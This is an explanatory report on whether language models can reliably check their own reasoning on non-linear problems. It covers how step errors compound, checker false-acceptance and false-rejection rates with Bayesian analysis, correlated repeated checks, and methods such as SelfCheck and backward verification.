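# Whether language models can reliably verify their own steps in hard, non-linear reasoning

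## What self-verification is, and why non-linear problems strain it

Self-verification is a language model's judgement, made without outside help, of whether its own reasoning or answer is correct. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, such as a word or a punctuation mark (Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math to Come*). A chatbot picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this loop checks the text, so a check has to come from generating more text. Either someone gives the model its finished solution and asks whether it is right, or the model stops partway through its working to recheck a line.

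People who build systems on language models use these verdicts to decide whether to trust an answer and which of several attempts to keep. The verdicts are easy to get because they need no answer key or expert. Their reliability is less clear, particularly when the solution is non-linear.

In this report, the generator is the model, or the single call to a model, that writes a solution. The checker, which many papers call the verifier, is the model or call that judges that solution. In self-verification, the generator and checker are the same model. A step is one inference, calculation or decision in a written solution. A trace is everything the model writes before its answer, including abandoned attempts.

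Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to write at length before answering, can produce very long traces. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, include OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini family among these models. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split 1,260 traces into pieces of about a sentence each. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 456 pieces per problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

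### The question

In *SelfCheck* (2023), Miao, Teh and Rainforth observed that even the strongest models make mistakes on problems that need "non-linear thinking", and asked whether a model could recognise the errors in its own step-by-step reasoning without external resources. That condition ruled out a separately trained checker, a logic solver, a database of facts, and even worked examples of checking written for the task.

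At the time, GPT-4 solved 42.5% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, when it wrote out its steps. Models have long since surpassed that figure, but whether they can reliably verify their own steps is still an open question. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 99.5% score for OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, which grades only the final answer. They then gave the same model logic problems that require a complete proof, which a program can check line by line. On one set, o4-mini scored 6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 22%.

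At the research frontier, models still have outside help with verification. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI proof that two classes of computational problem, VP and VNP, differ, which settled a conjecture from 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that both proofs came with verification in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language.

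### How small error rates add up

Miao and colleagues began from a simple worry. A model may seldom go wrong on any single step and still, over a long solution, probably go wrong somewhere. Suppose each step fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right only if all N steps are right. The chance of a right answer is then

(1 − ε)^N

and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that this never exceeds e^(−εN), so it shrinks exponentially with length. If each step is right 99% of the time, 50 steps are all right about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37%. Kontorovich carries the same sum to 1,000 steps and gets 0.004%. To bring off 50 steps nine times in ten, a model would need to be right on about 99.8% of them.

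Both assumptions are questionable for real traces. Independence fails because errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports state-tracking errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a faulty one. For a given overall error rate, clustering makes flawless solutions more common than the formula predicts, because many of the errors fall in solutions that already contain one.

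Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, go further and argue that a uniform error rate is the wrong picture altogether. By their account only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and the rest become more predictable as the text grows. They replace the single rate with two, one for a small number *k* of key tokens and one, close to zero, for the others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

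Here *n* is the total number of tokens, and *k* grows more slowly than *n*, so length alone does much less damage. Most of the risk sits in a few decisions, so a checker that spreads its effort evenly over every line puts most of it into lines that carry little risk.

The assumption that every step must be right holds for a finished proof, where the conclusion rests on every line, but not for a trace full of abandoned attempts. Lee and colleagues traced the effects of wrong steps in reasoning models' traces. Of these steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Another language model labelled the steps as right or wrong, so the percentages are not reliable to the decimal, but the gap is too wide for a few bad labels to explain. A checker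 that rejects a trace at its first mistake will therefore reject many correct answers. It needs to work out which steps the answer depends on before it can use their correctness to judge the answer.

### What makes reasoning non-linear

Linear reasoning runs straight from premises to answer. In non-linear reasoning, a solver may split a problem into cases and treat each one separately, or assume something temporarily to see where it leads. In a proof by contradiction, for example, the solver assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something impossible. The solver may also backtrack to an earlier point or drop the whole plan for another. A branch is the part of a trace that depends on one temporary assumption or one chosen approach.

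These kinds of reasoning are not unusual. Lee and colleagues counted 161 patterns of proof by contradiction in their 1,260 traces, and 2,514 in which a model worked through options by assuming one at a time.

In 1934, Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described systems of "natural deduction", which include rules for handling temporary assumptions. Jaśkowski drew a box around an assumption and everything that followed from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) explains that once the box is complete, no line inside it can justify a line outside. Only the box as a whole can justify a conclusion outside it. If assuming A led to X, the solver may write "if A, then X"; if assuming A led to a contradiction, the solver may write "not A". An argument by cases needs a statement that A or B holds, a box that derives the conclusion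 from A, and a box that derives the same conclusion from B.

Language models mostly write in prose, which doesn't mark where each assumption applies, as boxes do in some formal proofs. A checker has to work out which assumptions are in force at each line, because a line can be correct within its branch of the argument but false outside it.

### Two small equations

The equation |x − 2| = 2x + 1 splits into two cases, because the absolute value |x − 2| equals x − 2 when x is at least 2 and 2 − x when x is smaller.

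- Case x ≥ 2: x − 2 = 2x + 1, so x = −3.
- Case x < 2: 2 − x = 2x + 1, so x = 1/3.

The algebra is correct in both branches. But x = −3 violates the assumption that x is at least 2, under which the solver derived it, so the only root is 1/3. A checker that compares each line only with the line above will miss this error, because x = −3 does follow from the line above. To catch it, the checker must compare the result with the assumption that opened the branch. That assumption is only a few words back here, but it could be pages back in a trace of several hundred steps.

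The first branch correctly establishes that no root is 2 or more. The error comes if the solver then lists −3 from that branch as a root. A quick test that doesn't depend on the branches is to substitute −3 into the original equation, which gives 5 on the left side and −5 on the right.

Now take |x − 2| + |x| = 4, and suppose a generator writes this:

- For x ≥ 2, the equation becomes (x − 2) + x = 4, so x = 3.
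- For 0 ≤ x < 2, the left side is (2 − x) + x = 2, which is not 4, so this case has no solution.
- So x = 3 is a solution.

Every line is true, and substituting 3 gives 1 + 3 = 4, but the answer is incomplete because the generator never considered x below 0. In that case the equation becomes (2 − x) − x = 4, so x = −1, which is also a root because 3 + 1 = 4. Substitution exposed the false root of |x − 2| = 2x + 1, but it does not expose this error, because 3 is a root and the error is a missing case.

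SelfCheck rests on the principle that a whole solution is correct if each step is correct given the question and the steps before it, and the last step gives an answer in the required form. This works for a straight chain of deductions. With the omitted case, the result depends on how the checker reads the last line. The line is true if it means "3 is a solution" but false if it means "3 is the only solution", and to see that it is false, the checker must think of negative numbers by itself. Jaśkowski's rules would have exposed the gap, because they require an argument by cases to state explicitly that one of the cases must hold, and "x ≥ 2 or 0 ≤ x < 2" is not true of every number. A solver writing in prose, however, can leave that statement out.

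A checker that passes the incomplete solution commits a false acceptance, which means passing wrong reasoning. The opposite mistake, failing correct reasoning, is a false rejection. An example would be failing the solution of |x − 2| = 2x + 1 merely because −3 appears in the working.

### Checking a solution and checking that there is no other

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Quanta Magazine gives the standard example: breaking a large number into its prime factors is hard, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in December 2026, and most researchers think the answer is no.

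This asymmetry is a large part of the case for self-verification. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the common hope that a model may be able to recognise correct reasoning even if it struggles to produce correct answers reliably.

The asymmetry applies only to solutions that somebody has already found. There may be no short way to check the claim that nothing else works. Twenty independent yes-or-no assumptions make 1,048,576 combinations, and ruling them out one by one takes far longer than testing the one that worked. Some such claims do have short proofs. For example, a single loop with an odd number of nodes proves that a network can't be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. The absolute-value equations are easy too, because the line splits into only two or three intervals, which a careful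 reader can list. But nobody knows whether every negative claim of this sort has a short proof, and most computer scientists doubt it.

Having one solution to a problem also doesn't necessarily make it easier to find a different one. Yato and Seta's *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* (2003) showed that, for Sudoku generalised to grids of any size, finding another solution is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) notes that the task stays that hard however many solutions one already has.

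For other problems, a second solution is easy to find once you have the first. For example, if a round trip visits every point of a network once, travelling it backwards gives a second. Egidy, Glaßer and Godau prove in *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions* that you cannot infer how hard it is to find a second solution from how hard it is to find the first. Their proof uses artificial problems, so it doesn't show how any particular puzzle behaves. But it does mean that a checker cannot infer from an easy substitution that the rest of the job is easy.

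Complexity theory cannot settle whether language models check better than they solve. Kontorovich doubts that checking a research paper is much easier than writing one. Miao and colleagues concluded that 2023 models were better at generating than at checking. They suspected that training text contains few examples of checking, and that a checker tends to repeat the generator's mistakes. A shared error is a mistake that the checker misses for the same reason the generator made it.

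There is also hopeful evidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing a faulty inference that they reject when they see it alone. In those cases the model could spot the error but did not do so while writing the proof.

### From prompted checks to trained ones

The first attempts to have models check themselves relied on prompting. In 2022, Weng and colleagues hid a condition of the question and had the model try to recover it from its own conclusion. Methods that check individual steps, such as SelfCheck, followed in 2023. That year, Huang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* showed, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), that models often fail to repair their own reasoning without informative signals from outside. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati published a paper on the limits of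 self-verification in reasoning and planning, and Kamoi and colleagues published a critical survey of self-correction. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, gave researchers something new to study because they go back over their own work without being prompted to. From 2025, developers also trained models specifically to check proofs. By February 2026, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* had reported that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

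## What a passed self-check is worth as evidence

A passed self-check is evidence that a solution is right only if the checker passes right solutions more often than wrong ones. A checker that passed everything would pass every right solution, but its verdicts would be useless. Testing whether a checker passes right solutions more often requires running it on solutions whose correctness is already known from another source.

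### Two error rates, and why accuracy hides them

A checker's error rates are simple to measure. An answer key, a program or a human expert labels each solution in a batch from the generator as right or wrong, and the checker then judges the same batch. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the checker passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right ones that it fails.

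*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers that developers use to reward models during training. In one study, a language model checked solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. It passed 33.6% of the wrong solutions and failed 16.2% of the right ones. A simple program with an answer key passed none of the wrong solutions and failed 10.4% of the right ones.

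Many papers report only accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions as well as on the checker. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives the counts for two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that judged their own solutions to 500 MATH problems. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

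| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions passed | 266 of 295 | 385 of 385 |
| Wrong solutions passed | 70 of 205 | 100 of 115 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Solutions right before the check | 59% | 77% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 79% | 79% |

The two checks are equally accurate, but the smaller model caught two-thirds of its wrong solutions and the larger one caught 13%. The larger model's check would have been 77% accurate if it had passed every solution. The last row doesn't distinguish the models either, unless it is compared with the row above. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between those two rows "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, and it is about 20 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. A user who keeps generating solutions until one passes can expect roughly that improvement, given enough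 attempts.

Accuracy can mislead in the other direction too. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, the 8B model solved one, and its check rejected all 30 of its answers. The check was therefore 29/30 accurate, even though it rejected the only correct answer.

Self-checks err more often by passing wrong work than by rejecting correct work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. With errors this lopsided, a model's checking accuracy can rise simply because it answers more questions correctly.

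### Judging a solution, a step or the first error

A claim that a checker is right 85% of the time could refer to any of three jobs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares them on the same 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps. The paper scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items they pass and the share of incorrect items they reject. A checker that passes everything therefore scores 50%.

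| Checker | Whole solution | Each step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 75.2% | 46.1% |

Judging whole solutions is the easiest task for a checker to score well on, partly because it can get credit for rejecting a flawed solution for the wrong reason. If it objects to a sound third step and misses the real mistake in the seventh, its verdict still counts as correct but wouldn't help someone repair the solution.

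How well a model checks steps also depends on how it is asked. When Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B label every step, and took the first error from those labels, its score for locating the error rose from 46.1% to 66.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, but some weaker models did worse on a stricter measure that penalises lopsided errors.

When checking single steps, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%, which is the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught. The harmonic mean of those two shares, a stricter measure, was 18.4%. Together these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones.

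Labelling steps also requires deciding how to label the steps that follow from a mistake. Suppose a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3, then does valid algebra with the 2. *ProcessBench* (2024) treats the correctness of those later steps as debatable, so it asks only for the earliest error. Pandit and colleagues count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. Step-level error rates from the two benchmarks therefore don't measure the same thing. In a trace that backtracks, the first error may not affect the answer.

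A checker's error rate for whole solutions can differ greatly from its error rate for steps. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and it rejects any solution with a rejected step, it will reject 64% of flawless 50-step solutions. The calculation below requires rates for whole solutions. It also requires a definition of a correct solution, because labels based only on the final answer count a flawed solution as correct if it reaches the right answer by luck.

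### From error rates to a probability

Let *p* be the share of solutions that are right before any check, *t* the share of right solutions that the checker passes, and *f* the share of wrong solutions that it passes. Of all solutions, a fraction *pt* are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The chance that a passed solution is right is the first fraction divided by their sum, which is Bayes' rule:

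P(right | pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker passes 95% of right solutions and 35% of wrong ones, close to the 90% and 34% of the 8B model above. If it checks 1,000 solutions, half of them right, it passes 475 right ones and 175 wrong ones. A solution that passes therefore has a 73% chance of being right.

On hard problems, perhaps only one solution in ten is right. Out of 1,000 solutions, the same checker then passes 95 of the 100 right ones and 315 of the 900 wrong ones, so a solution that passes has a 23% chance of being right. That chance is lower than before because more of the solutions are wrong, not because the checker is worse. A fail is much more informative here, since fewer than 1% of the solutions that fail are right (5 of 590).

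*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of odds, which makes the checker's contribution easier to see:

odds after a pass = odds before × t/f

Here t/f is 0.95/0.35, or about 2.7. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2.7 to 9, a probability of 23%, as before. If the checker passes right and wrong solutions equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

The formula also gives the largest share of wrong solutions a checker can pass if a passed solution is to have a 90% chance of being right. That share is 10.6% when half of all solutions are right and 1.2% when one in ten is.

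The error rates also vary by setting. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions. Checkers rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, often after making a mistake in their own attempt. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the false rejection rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest.

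False acceptance depended more on which model wrote the solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If the checker in the example passed 83% of wrong solutions instead of 35%, a pass would raise the probability that a solution is correct from 10% to only 11%.

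### What repetition buys

An obvious remedy is to check again. Suppose one solution in ten is right, and a solution must pass eight checks. If the checks are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the solution is right by about 2.7, and eight passes multiply them by about 2,950. A solution that passes all eight then has a 99.7% chance of being right, up from 10%.

That figure assumes that every check has the same two error rates on every solution. It also assumes that passing one check makes a wrong solution no more likely to pass the next, and likewise for a right solution. Even if both assumptions hold, a right solution passes all eight checks only 66% of the time.

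Now suppose that every check misses the same fifth of the wrong solutions. The overall false acceptance rate stays at 35% if each of the other wrong solutions has an independent 18.75% chance of passing each check. Each right solution still has an independent 95% chance of passing each check. Of 1,000 solutions, 66 right ones pass all eight checks, along with the 180 wrong ones that every check misses. A solution that passes all eight then has a 27% chance of being right.

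| Passes in a row | Independent checks | Checks that share a fifth of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 45% | 31% |
| 3 | 69% | 32% |
| 5 | 94% | 30% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 27% |

The right-hand column peaks at three passes and then falls. By that point the checks have removed nearly all the errors they can catch, and each further check mostly discards correct solutions. If the checks rejected the same 5% of correct solutions every time instead of a new 5%, the figure for eight passes would be 35%.

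Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. If a fraction *s* of wrong solutions always passes and no right solution ever fails, then no number of checks can take the probability above

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, this ceiling is 36%. Han also shows that repeated checks can eventually do harm even if the errors are nearly, rather than completely, undetectable. In one example, the reliability of passed answers peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

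Majority voting, like requiring every check to pass, is less useful when the checks tend to make the same errors. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated a majority vote of five checks, each with a 35% error rate. Balanced accuracy rose by 11 points when the errors were independent and fell by about 1 point when they were strongly aligned.

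Real models seem closer to the case where judges share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine verdicts carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.98% of the time. These were short classification tasks, so the amount of overlap may differ for long solutions. But repeated self-checking runs the same model several times, which gives a less varied panel than nine different models.

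### Can a source vouch for itself?

Ludwig Wittgenstein objects to this sort of checking in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in Hauptli's lecture notes on the book). If nobody can test the mental picture, it can't confirm the memory. Wittgenstein compares the attempt to buying several copies of the same newspaper to make sure its reports are true.

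Repeating a self-check can catch slips that vary from run to run, but it misses the errors that the model makes every time. Similarly, comparing two copies of a newspaper can expose a smudge or a misprint in one of them, but both copies will contain any mistake that the reporter made.

The bootstrapping problem is a related puzzle about how anyone could learn that a source is reliable. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel described a driver who believes, whenever she looks at her fuel gauge, that the tank is as full as the gauge shows. She also notices what the gauge shows, and concludes that it was right that time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked it against anything else.

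Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge works, each step of her reasoning seems to meet that standard, yet the whole procedure is plainly no good. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable.

One could require people to know that a source is reliable before they rely on it. That would stop the driver, but as *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* notes, it leads to the "problem of the criterion", where learning that one source is reliable seems to require another source, which would also need vetting. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* says reliabilists can either argue that circular reasoning is less bad than it looks or deny that their theory permits it. It finds problems with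 the existing attempts to defend circular reasoning.

A developer can easily make the mistake of measuring a model's error rates against its own verdicts. A consistent checker will then show almost no false acceptances, however many wrong solutions it passes. Even a log of ten thousand passed self-checks can't show how often the model accepts wrong solutions if nobody compared any of them with an outside answer.

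Passing a self-check is still evidence that a solution is right if the check fails wrong solutions more often than right ones. The driver's test could not have failed, because she compared the gauge with a belief she had taken from the gauge, and the two would have agreed even if the gauge was broken. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was 1, so passing the test left the odds unchanged. For the 8B model in the table, a pass multiplied the odds that the solution was right by 2.6. For the 70B model it multiplied them by only 1.15, which is barely better than the driver's test.

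A model's check of its own work can still be useful evidence if its mistakes in checking differ from its mistakes in solving. They sometimes do, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou found when models rejected their own faulty inferences. How often they differ has to be tested empirically and can't be determined from the model's own verdicts.

### What to measure before trusting a pass

The numbers have to come from the same generator, the same checker and the same kind of problem that the user cares about.

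- **The share of solutions that are right before checking.** The same pass can mean 73% or 23% depending on this figure, so a benchmark average won't do if the real problems are harder.
- **Both error rates, on the generator's own solutions.** Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting them with confidence intervals, along with how often the checker returns no usable verdict. Planted errors are a poor substitute, because a checker can be excellent on those and, as Han points out, still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. The labels need auditing too. By Gupta and Joshi's account, errors affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of judgements on single steps.
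- **Enough wrong solutions, from enough different problems.** To show with 95% confidence that a checker passes fewer than 1.2% of wrong solutions, one needs about 250 of them and not a single pass. They should come from 250 different problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a rule-based checker's errors clustered so heavily that eight solutions to one problem were worth about 1.7 independent ones.
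- **A breakdown by task and difficulty.** *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that language models had written. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that failed every solution they saw, right or wrong. The average false rejection rate would have been a bad guide to any single program.
- **At least two verdicts on each wrong solution, if the plan is to repeat the check.** With a 35% false acceptance rate, independent checks would both pass a wrong solution 12% of the time. In the example with the shared fifth, both would pass it 23% of the time. Two verdicts per solution are enough to estimate this correlation, but not to find the ceiling. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per solution could hardly distinguish errors that always passed from errors that passed 97% of the time, while fifty could.

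## Asking a model to check a single step

The simplest self-check is to show a model its finished solution and ask whether it is right. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang et al., 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, using equal numbers of sound and faulty solutions from six sets of problems. GPT-3.5 passed 97% of the sound solutions and 93% of the faulty ones, so a pass was almost no evidence that a solution was sound, multiplying the odds by only 1.04.

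Asking a model to check one step at a time helped very little when Miao and colleagues tested it. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the steps so far and the next step to judge. Its balanced accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 55.0% for judging the whole solution and 50% for guessing. The methods that did better changed either the information given to the checker or the task it performed.

### Showing the checker only what a step needs

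Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the checker. The tenth step of a solution may depend on only two of the lines before it, but the checker receives all of them. So they had the generator write in a format they call Natural Program. The generator first lists the facts in the question as numbered premises, then labels each step with the numbers of the lines it uses. A separate call to the model then checks each step, given only that step and the lines it cites. The solution passes if every step passes.

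With this procedure, GPT-3.5 passed 85% of the sound solutions and caught 54% of the faulty ones, up from 7%. The improvement depended on both trimming the context and including a worked example of a check in the prompt. Balanced accuracy was 69% with both, 53% without the example, and 57% with the example but the full context. On a puzzle in which each step depends on all the earlier ones, the method caught only 6% of the faulty solutions.

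Having GPT-3.5 vote ten times on each step instead of once hardly helped. On a set of addition and subtraction problems, it raised the share of faulty solutions caught from 38% to 40%. The model mostly missed the same errors every time.

Whether some of the rejections are right depends on what the check is for. One problem gives 0.81 inches of rain in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The generator subtracted correctly and got 0.46, but cited only the line about April. The check rejected the step because 0.81 does not appear in that line. That objection is useful for auditing a proof, but it throws out a correct solution when only the answer matters. When Ling and colleagues filtered solutions this way before a majority vote, the accuracy of the final answers fell slightly.

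### Working backwards from the answer

In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) check the final answer instead of the steps. They assume the answer is true, hide one of the numbers in the question and ask the model to work out the hidden number.

In one example, Dana earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The question is how much she earns at the weekend, and the right answer is (10 + 3) × 13 = $169. To check it, the method adds the statement that Dana earned $169 at the weekend and replaces Saturday's 10 with X. The model solves (X + 3) × 13 = 169 and gets 10, which matches the original number. The method hides each number in turn, repeats every test ten times, and keeps whichever of five candidate answers gets the most matches.

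Friday's 9 hours can't be recovered this way, because they don't affect the answer. A misreading is a worse problem. Suppose the generator counts Friday as part of the weekend and answers 22 × 13 = $286. A checker that reads the question correctly gets X = 19 for Saturday, which doesn't match the question. A checker that repeats the misreading solves (9 + X + 3) × 13 = 286 and gets X = 10, which does match. This second checker will recover all four numbers in the question from the wrong answer, but none from the right answer.

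The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the check raised an OpenAI model's score from 60.8% to 65.1%. Majority voting without any check reached 78.0%, and adding the backward check to the vote raised that to 78.3%. The method also relies on the model to rewrite the question and answer as a statement, which can introduce mistakes. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) replaces that rewriting with a fixed template.

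Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a backward check tests only the answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning will pass. Like substitution in the two absolute-value equations, it can show that a root is false but not that one is missing.

### SelfCheck: doing the step again

Miao and colleagues thought models were better at generating than at checking, so they turned the check into a generation task. In SelfCheck, the model does the step again without seeing the original, then compares the two versions. Each step takes four separate calls:

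1. Target extraction: the model reads the question and the solution up to and including the step, and describes in one sentence what the step does, without copying it.
2. Information collection: the model picks out the earlier steps and the sentences of the question that the step directly follows from.
3. Regeneration: the model receives the target and the selected lines, but not the original step, and tries to reach the target.
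4. Comparison: the model decides whether the new version supports the original step's conclusion, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

Their own example asks for the area inside a curve made up of the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. Writing z as x + yi turns this condition into x/(x² + y²) = 1/6, or 6x = x² + y². The generator got that far correctly, then tried to complete the square and wrote

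(x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4

This is a circle of radius 3/2, with area 9π/4.

To check that step, the model first described its target as completing the square to put the equation in the standard form of a circle. It then selected a single line as the necessary information, 6x = x² + y². The calculation from there is short. Moving 6x across gives x² − 6x + y² = 0, and adding 9 to both sides gives

(x − 3)² + y² = 9

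The radius is therefore 3 and the area is 9π, four times the generator's answer. The regenerated step produced this circle, and the comparison correctly showed a contradiction.

The two steps after the mistake state the radius and the area, and both follow correctly from the wrong equation. A checker that assumes the earlier steps are right should therefore pass them and fail only the mistaken step, out of eight in the solution.

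SelfCheck then turns the step verdicts into a confidence weight between 0 and 1. If *c* steps came back as contradicted and *u* as not directly related, the weight is

w = 2 × sigmoid(−λ₁c − λ₀u) = 2 / (1 + e^(λ₁c + λ₀u))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Miao and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₀ to 0.3 throughout. A solution with no failures has weight 1. One contradiction lowers the weight to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while one unrelated verdict lowers it only to 0.85. Supported steps don't raise the weight, because length alone doesn't make a solution better.

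The circle solution would therefore get a weight of 0.54 if its other seven steps passed. The weights are meant for voting, where each answer receives the total weight of the solutions that reached it. Two solutions with the same wrong answer and one contradiction each have a total weight of 1.08, so they outvote a single solution whose steps all passed.

The formula counts failures, so it also penalises longer solutions. If the check wrongly contradicts 5% of sound steps, a flawless 40-step solution will have two contradictions on average, and two contradictions give a weight of 0.24. The number of model calls is another obstacle. At four calls per step, a trace of 456 pieces, the average for QwQ-32B on AIME problems, would need more than 1,800 calls.

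### How well SelfCheck worked in 2023

On 100 questions from MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics set, SelfCheck with GPT-3.5 had a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 55.0% for checking whole solutions. Much of that improvement came from the trimmed context. When Miao and colleagues kept the first two stages but asked directly for errors instead of regenerating the step, GPT-3.5 scored 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example. With only 100 questions, the remaining 2.5-point difference is weak evidence that regenerating the step helps.

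Keeping only the solutions with high weights raised the share that were correct from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. Stricter thresholds also discarded more correct solutions.

SelfCheck also tests its method for choosing between two solutions to the same question. When the two disagree, neither has a majority, so a plain vote has to pick at random. The check can change the result only when exactly one solution is right. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of those cases in which the check led to the right answer, compared with 50% for a random pick.

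| Problems | Who checks whom | Plain vote | SelfCheck | Right choice when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 checks itself | 71.7% | 74.3% | 61% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 checks itself | 87.1% | 86.9% | 48% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 62% |
| MathQA | GPT-3.5 checks itself | 59.2% | 64.6% | 70% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 checks itself | 78.3% | 80.9% | 74% |
| MathQA | GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 76% |
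| MATH | GPT-3.5 checks itself | 35.8% | 38.0% | 59% |
| MATH | GPT-4 checks itself | 47.9% | 51.3% | 67% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 | 47.9% | 48.9% | 55% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4 did not benefit from checking its own solutions, but it benefited slightly when the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because two different models share fewer errors. That is plausible, but there were only 41 questions out of 500 on which exactly one of GPT-4's two solutions was right, and on MATH, GPT-4 checked its own work better than GPT-3.5 did.

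*LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) later retested SelfCheck with GPT-4 as the checker of other models' solutions. GPT-4 had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. On multi-step arithmetic, SelfCheck was correct 81% of the time, compared with 43% for a plain yes-or-no question about each step. On competition problems, the figures were 40% and 33%.

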